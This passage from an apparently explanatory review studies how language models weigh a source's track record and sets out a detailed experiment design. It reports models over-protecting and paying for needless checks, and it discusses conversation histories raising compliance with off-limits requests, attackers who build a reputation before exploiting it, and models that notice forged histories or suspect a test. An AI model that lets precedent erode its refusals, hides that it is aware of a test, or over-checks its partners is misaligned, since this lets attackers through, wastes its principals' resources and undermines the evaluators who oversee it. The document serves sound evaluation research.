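The researchers also wrote 36 pairs of prompts that differed in the partner's history or in the rules behind it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed their choice between the two prompts in exactly the 31 pairs where the best choice changed, so their choices responded to the evidence. But they made the best choice on both prompts in only 97%, 86% and 94% of the pairs, respectively.

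In one pair of cases, the model had to choose a contract for its partner. After a success, the basic contract was cheapest, and after a failure, a contract tied to performance was worth paying for. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure. They were right to choose more protection after the failure, but they were too cautious in both cases.

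Several models also paid for checks they didn't need. In the 32 scenarios where checking the partner cost more than it was worth, Sonnet paid for a check 29 times and Gemini 26 times. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary checks would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by 0.046. Haiku 4.5 also skipped 8 of 42 worthwhile checks.

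To see whether bad estimates caused these errors, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that the evidence implied in 24 of the scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Accurate probabilities alone therefore left each model with only one fewer mistake. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) similarly reports that agents that remembered their experience with peers consulted different ones, but the study detected no gain in the accuracy of their answers.

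These results are evidence against a general tendency to over-trust, because the most common fault was too much protection. They don't settle how models treat a record in conversation, where nobody states the partner's probabilities. Counting checks can also be misleading, since a model may check less or check different things as a task goes on for reasons unrelated to trust. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) therefore measures trust by comparing how often a model spends resources to verify a partner's work with how often the same model does so without any memory of the partner.

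### Keeping the score outside the model

If models use a record better once someone has scored it, software can do the scoring. BaRe-Mem, a system by Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), gives a model a running estimate of each adviser's reliability. Every estimate starts at one half and moves up or down with each answer that someone checks. It also depends on the model's internal representation of the question, unlike a simple Beta update, so an adviser can count as reliable in science and unreliable in grammar. The software then reduces the weight that the model's internal calculations give to text from less reliable advisers.

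Ranking the advisers doesn't help if all of them are bad, so BaRe-Mem also estimates how well the model would do alone. Let T be the reliability of the best adviser, ρ the model's accuracy with trustworthy advice, κ its accuracy alone and δ the accuracy it loses to bad advice. The model consults its advisers only if

Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ) ≥ κ

If, for example, the model is right 65% of the time alone and 85% with good advice, and bad advice lowers its accuracy by 20 points, it should consult when T is at least 0.50. This threshold rises with the model's own accuracy, so if the model is right 75% of the time alone and the other figures are unchanged, T has to be at least 0.67.

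Feng and colleagues tested the system by replacing a growing share of the advice with fluent wrong answers. On the harder tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 66.5% without advice. With advice but no reliability memory, its score fell from 69.8% to 50.6% as the replaced share rose from none to all. With the memory, its score fell only from 76.1% to 68.6%. The model also consulted its advisers less often, dropping from 90% of questions to 21%.

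Learning from a record of right and wrong answers works only if someone verifies at least some of the answers. Even then, a source can build a good record in order to exploit it later. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines each agent's reputation with an assessment of its current answer, and limits the joint influence of agents that run on the same model. In debates about mathematics problems where some agents were attackers, MiniRep averaged 62.0% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. Some of the attackers answered honestly until they had earned a reputation. When there were no attackers, MiniRep did better than the alternatives on only some tasks.

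### Where models react too much or too little

Models seem to trust a source about as much as they should when the input shows which of its earlier answers were correct and the new question resembles the old ones. Several models in the river and urn experiments came close to the uniform-prior standard, which would be unlikely if models generally ignored accuracy records.

Models react too little to a source's track record mainly when they have to mark the earlier answers themselves and can more easily go by the current ones. Conversations usually require them to do this marking, because a source's statements seldom come marked right or wrong. The evidence comes from small models, so larger ones may do better, but any listener has difficulty learning from an unmarked record.

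Some models in these experiments overreacted to a source's record in one of two ways. Some trusted a source with a good record even on subjects where that record was weak evidence, as DeepSeek did with religion. Some older models reacted so strongly to a bad record that they rejected correct answers. Only the first is over-trust, and it depended heavily on the model.

None of these experiments tested a user's track record. The sources were other agents, invented villagers and simulated partners, whom a model has less reason to please. A user's record might matter less because models already defer to users. But in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, credible outside sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did, so a good record could still increase a user's influence.

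## How to test whether a model over-trusts a source

One experiment could separate the four explanations of how a track record affects a model. It would keep the wording of the final claim or request fixed and vary the earlier conversation and who sends the final message. The most informative change is to have a new source send that message, because this should shrink an effect caused by trust in the original source, but not necessarily one caused by the conversation's pattern or length.

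No published study appears to have tried this with requests, and the closest experiments concern claims. Guan kept the village log the same and varied which forecaster endorsed a claim. Zhou and colleagues swapped a reliable and an unreliable peer in the last round. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports a test in which the speaker changed partway through. One speaker relied on the listener to fill in what she left unsaid, and the other meant only what her words stated. When instructions were incomplete, models gave lower confidence ratings with the literal speaker, by 0.6 points on a four-point scale for GPT, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. When instructions were clear, the speaker made no difference. Models can therefore keep track of who is talking, although this test examined how they interpret people and did not measure trust.

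Official guidance doesn't cover such an experiment either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, mentions multi-turn tests in its *Best Practice* (2026) but excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. This experiment would test both. Cisco (2026), which sells security products, observes that American and European frameworks call for robustness testing but don't specify how the interaction should run.

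### Setting up the conversations

Suppose an assistant works in a shared chat at a small firm. Its instructions list two employees, Maria and Tom, with the same job and permissions, and every message starts with the sender's name. The instructions list both because an unexplained sender might look like an intruder. One employee, the regular, sends twenty messages. Then either the regular or the other employee, the newcomer, sends the final message. Maria should be the regular in half of the conversations and Tom in the other half, so that neither name can explain the result. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* describes a similar precaution, in which the user and an outside source swapped wrong answers.

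After each of the twenty messages, the experimenter gives the model a short note recording whether the claim proved right or, for a request, whether the person used the help as promised. The experimenter can then turn a good record into a bad one by changing a few words in the notes, without changing the messages or the assistant's replies. The claims should concern made-up facts about the firm, so that the model cannot check them itself.

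| What varies | Versions | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Good, mixed, bad, none | Does the response depend on how well the source behaved? |
| Last speaker | Regular, newcomer | Does the effect belong to a person or to the conversation? |
| Earlier text | The twenty exchanges, irrelevant text of equal length | Is length enough? |
| Assistant's replies | Real replies, neutral text of equal length | Is the model following its own precedent? |
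| Outcome notes | Present, absent | Is familiarity enough? |
| Subject | Same as the record, different | Does the model extend the record too far? |

Fourteen conditions are enough. Six pair each record (good, mixed or bad) with each of the two speakers. Two more are the direct request and the irrelevant text. The other six start from the good record and change only the replies, the notes or the subject, for each speaker. Crossing everything would give 128 combinations, many of them meaningless, since a conversation without a record has no outcomes to reveal.

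Deleting the assistant's replies would be a poor control because, as *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, it also shortens the input and moves the remaining messages. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues avoided this by using neutral replies of matching length. They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final result, though most replacements changed nothing. The same method could show which earlier answer had set a precedent.

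*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) recommends comparing how a model responds to the full history, the user's messages alone and the last message alone. This separates the effect of the assistant's messages from the effect of the user's, but only changing the speaker can separate the effect of what the user said from the effect of who the user is.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares each condition with a direct request or with a claim from someone with no track record. The last row adds the possibility that any long input changes the model's behaviour.

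| Explanation | Good record, regular speaks | Good record, newcomer speaks | Neutral assistant replies | Irrelevant text | No outcome notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct earns trust | More compliance | Most of the increase disappears | Increase remains | No increase | Smaller increase |
| The model continues its own pattern | More compliance if it has been answering | Increase may remain | Increase disappears | No increase | Increase remains |
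| The model weighs reliability | Claim has more influence | Claim counts as a stranger's | Extra influence remains | No extra influence | Extra influence disappears |
| The model ignores records | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Length alone matters | Some change | Same change | Same change | Same change | Nearly the same change |

Changing the subject should reduce trust based on a source's past accuracy more than trust based on its past conduct, because honesty presumably depends less on the subject than knowledge does.

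One comparison between the regular and the newcomer is not enough, because a new name alone could weaken imitation and look like a loss of trust. The bad record solves this problem. A listener who judges people by their records should favour the regular after a good record and the newcomer after a bad one, while imitation gives no reason for such a reversal. The central quantity is therefore

reputation effect = (regular − newcomer after a good record) − (regular − newcomer after a bad record)

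This also removes the effect of any general caution that notes about misuse might cause, as long as that caution affects both speakers equally. Because Tom and Maria are colleagues, the model may judge him partly by her behaviour, which could make the estimate too low.

If the track record has no measured effect, the model may have ignored the record or failed to read it. To find out which, the experimenter should ask the model who sent the last message and how many of the regular's claims were right. These questions belong in separate copies of the conversation because they could prompt the model to use the record.

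### Measuring over-trust in claims

For claims, over-trust is the observed shift in log-odds minus the shift that the probabilistic standard allows. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A question about the firm has four possible answers, and the model gives each a probability of 25% when nobody endorses any. If the newcomer endorses an answer, the model raises that answer's probability to 50%. If the regular endorses it instead, after being right on 18 of 20 claims, the model raises it to 96%. The newcomer's endorsement therefore multiplies the odds by 3, and the regular's multiplies them by 72. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.10 and 4.28.

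With four equally likely options, the listener should believe the endorsed answer as much as they expect the source to be right. The table gives that figure for the three priors used earlier, and how far the model's belief exceeds it in log-odds.

| Prior | Belief allowed after newcomer | Belief allowed after regular | Excess for newcomer | Excess for regular | Excess due to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
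| Uniform | 50% | 86% | 0.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Sceptic | 20% | 67% | 1.39 | 2.49 | 1.10 |
| Believer | 80% | 87% | −1.39 | 1.31 | 2.69 |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. It is positive in every row, so the model gave the record too much weight by all three standards.

The newcomer also helps with the objection that nobody knows the right prior. If the model believes a newcomer 50% of the time, its prior should average about 50%. After 18 right claims in 20, no Beta prior with that average can justify more than 90% belief, so the model's 96% is too high for any such prior. A listener who thought that all sources were either nearly perfect or nearly always wrong could still defend 96%, but would need a reason for that view.

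However, the newcomer's figure may not reflect trust. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) took questions that six open models had answered correctly, inserted a wrong answer six times and asked again. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers when no speaker was named, 57.4% when each line was labelled "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, and 79.4% when the lines were attributed to a panel of experts. They changed only 10.3% of their correct answers when asked to check them, and 19.7% after six lines of neutral reminders.

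Hu and Qu's models have at most nine billion parameters, and six repetitions is a lot. Still, most of the effect that earlier experiments had attributed to peers remained without the peers. A test of over-trust should therefore include the claim with no speaker. The effect of the claim itself is less likely to distort the excess due to the record than the other two columns, because the regular and the newcomer make the same claim in the same words.

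The experimenter should calculate each shift for each question, then average across questions. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the experimenter can estimate them by asking each question repeatedly and counting the answers. If all the answers agree, the estimated log-odds are infinite, so experimenters usually add half an answer to each side of the count.

### Measuring over-trust in requests

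The test needs two sets of requests. Discretionary requests, such as one for a copy of the customer list, are acceptable or not depending on who asks. Off-limits requests, such as one for help making a dangerous substance, should be refused whatever the asker's record. Without the second set, a model that reacted to every record would look like one that reacts only when the record matters. For the same reason, Chu and Huang included five pairs of prompts in which the partner's history or the rules changed but the best decision did not.

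The compliance rates below are also invented. They assume 700 different requests for each figure.

| Condition | Discretionary | Off-limits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 40% | 6% |
| Irrelevant text | 41% | 6% |
| Good record, regular | 62% | 15% |
| Good record, newcomer | 45% | 14% |
| Bad record, regular | 30% | 13% |
| Bad record, newcomer | 43% | 13% |
| Good record, regular, neutral replies | 60% | 7% |

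On discretionary requests, the model complies with the regular 17 points more often than with the newcomer after a good record, and 13 points less often after a bad one. The reputation effect is the difference between these, 30 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23 to 37. This model clearly uses the record, and in the right direction. We can't tell from compliance rates whether it relies on the record too much, because that depends on how much harm a dishonest user could do with the list.

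The standard is stricter for off-limits requests, where any reputation effect above zero is over-trust. Compliance rises from 6% for the direct request to 15% after the good record, but it is also 14% for the newcomer. The reputation effect is therefore only 1 point, with an interval of about −4 to 6, and an evaluator who ran only a simple before-and-after test would wrongly attribute the rise to trust. With neutral replies, compliance falls back to 7%, so the likely cause is the precedent set by the model's own earlier replies. This is a real safety problem, but training the model to be more suspicious of users would be the wrong remedy.

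If the newcomer's rate after the good record had been 6% instead of 14%, the reputation effect would have been 9 percentage points, with an interval of about 4 to 14, and the verdict would have been over-trust. In either case, the off-limits set has to be large, because a record that led the model to comply with even 3% of dangerous requests would matter, and an interval as wide as the one in the example could easily fail to reveal an effect that small.

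### One failure after a good record

A source may behave well to gain trust it can later exploit, so the experiment should also measure how quickly the model's trust falls after a claim proves wrong. The source makes ten claims that prove right and an eleventh that proves wrong. The experimenter then compares how much the source's next claim influences the model with how much influence the source had just before the failure.

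Under the uniform prior, one wrong claim after ten right ones lowers the regular's expected reliability from 11/12 to 11/13, or from 92% to 85%. This seemingly small drop halves the factor by which an endorsement multiplies the odds, and a first failure has the same effect however long the perfect record was. The regular then needs eleven more right claims to recover its former influence. A listener who suspects deliberate deception should react much more strongly, since one lie is enough to expose someone who was only pretending to be honest.

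The fall should be steeper for requests. In the earlier attacker example, each harmless turn divides the odds that the user is an attacker by 1.25, while one telling request multiplies them by 200. Even if no attackers hide by acting harmless, it takes 24 harmless turns to offset one telling request. A model that returned to full compliance after two or three polite messages would be doing so far too soon.

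*Trust Between AI Agents* contains the closest existing test. Three copies of a model played a series of games with a scripted teammate, and checking any player's work cost a coin. Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game with no memory of earlier games, 1.3 when it remembered a teammate who was always right, and 2.5 on average when the teammate was right for three games and then wrong for two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 5.3, 2.2 and 2.9 checks in the same conditions, and trust took longer to recover than to form.

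Two failures in a row also had a more lasting effect than two failures far apart. The failing teammate received 57% of Sonnet's checks after consecutive failures, compared with 24% after spread-out ones. Simple counting would predict at least as many checks after the spread-out failures, since one of them was more recent. The experiment did not test a single late failure, because its only one-failure schedule put the failure in the first game. It also had only ten runs for each schedule with failures.

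After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at the teammate who had failed, whereas Opus and Sonnet rechecked the whole team. The test should therefore also include a newcomer who speaks after the failure. If the model trusts the newcomer less too, it has become more cautious in general, not just toward the source that failed.

### How many items the experiment needs

An item is one claim or request, in all its versions. Running one item a hundred times gives a precise result for that item but reveals little about others, and a claim that a model over-trusts a source is about the wider population of similar items. *New Report*, in which the US standards institute NIST summarizes work by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), likewise distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

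Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a rise in compliance from 30% to 40%, using one answer per item and different items in each condition. The number of items per condition is

n = [1.96·√(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84·√(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. About 350 independent items per condition are enough for one comparison. The reputation effect combines four rates instead of two, so detecting a 10-point effect takes about twice as many items per condition, or roughly 700. Rewordings of the same request do not count as independent items.

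Using the same items in every condition reduces the number of items needed, because each item serves as its own control. Jordan did this with 60 items. For Claude Opus 5, increasing the runs per item from one to ten narrowed the margin of error only from 12.9 to 8.6 points, while increasing the number of items from ten to 60 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7. With that much variation between items, about 90 items with ten runs each would be enough to detect a 10-point change between two conditions, but detecting the reputation effect would take more items.

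The confidence interval should come from a bootstrap over items. A computer draws a new set of items from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the effect. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. All the runs and versions of an item stay together in each draw. NIST also recommends mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each item and often give narrower intervals, but require more assumptions. Either would improve on common practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

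The experimenter should publish the main comparison, the two sets of requests and the priors before collecting data. Otherwise, with fourteen conditions and several priors, they could easily find some comparison that looks like over-trust.

### Errors in judging

Another language model usually judges whether an answer complies, and it makes mistakes. Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of compliant answers but also labels 5% of refusals as compliant. A true rise in compliance from 30% to 40% then appears as a rise from 30.5% to 39%. Detecting this smaller effect takes about 38% more items.

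Errors that differ between conditions are worse because they can make an effect appear where there is none. If the same judge counted 10% of refusals as compliance after a long conversation, a true compliance rate that stayed at 30% would appear to rise from 30.5% to 34%. In Jordan's experiment with requests from public test sets, the two judges disagreed on 18.3% of answers to direct requests and 11.1% of answers in longer conversations, so error rates could plausibly differ between conditions. Jordan's judges saw only the final request and the answer, so they could not react to the track record itself.

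People should also label a sample of answers from every condition. Jordan labelled 100 answers and matched the judges on 91% of those where the two judges agreed. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labelled the answer a refusal and Jordan labelled it compliance.

### Forged histories and models that notice a test

The experiment needs identical assistant replies in several conditions, so most of its conversation histories have to be forged, and models can sometimes detect this. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into the assistant's side of conversations about harmless preferences, such as independent versus big-budget games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted text that opposed its own preference in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never identified its own text as inserted.

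The model could also resist inserted text without noticing, or at least without reporting, that the text was inserted. When the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in 28% of cases while still accepting the reply as its own. An experimenter who only asked the model whether the history was genuine would miss these cases. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recognition and resistance separately. They also found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected recognition, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected resistance.

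Replies by another model in the conversation history cause further problems. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that such replies shift a model's later output. Most of the shift disappears within one or two turns, but some remains up to the twelfth. *CONFETTI* (2025) warns that ideal replies in the history can artificially improve later answers, because the model learns from them as examples.

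The best compromise is to let the tested model answer the twenty messages itself, without outcome notes, and then reuse those replies in every condition. The replies are then in the model's own words, although it didn't write any of them in response to a bad record. A smaller set of live conversations can show whether reusing replies affects the results. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) tested machine translation and found significant differences between scripted and live conversations in four of twelve comparisons, all favouring the live ones. Trust may be more sensitive to scripting than translation is.

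A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. This distorts the measured effect of reputation if the change of speaker causes the suspicion, but not if the suspicion affects the model's responses to the regular and the newcomer equally. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report any remarks a model makes about being evaluated, and cautions that a lack of such remarks doesn't prove the model is unaware. Small technical details can also affect results. Wang and colleagues found that their testing software had added hidden formatting tags to some assistant messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned those messages.

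### Models that change during the experiment

A company can change the model behind a product name without telling its users. Eight of the nine names that Jordan tested did not refer to a fixed version, so anyone who repeats the experiment may be testing different models. Ulurmak and Kurban call for tests that use a fixed version. Where a company doesn't offer one, the experimenter should run all the conditions in random order over a short period, so that an unannounced update would affect all the conditions about equally. If the tests with a good record all ran in one week and those with a bad record in the next, an update between them could look like an effect of reputation.
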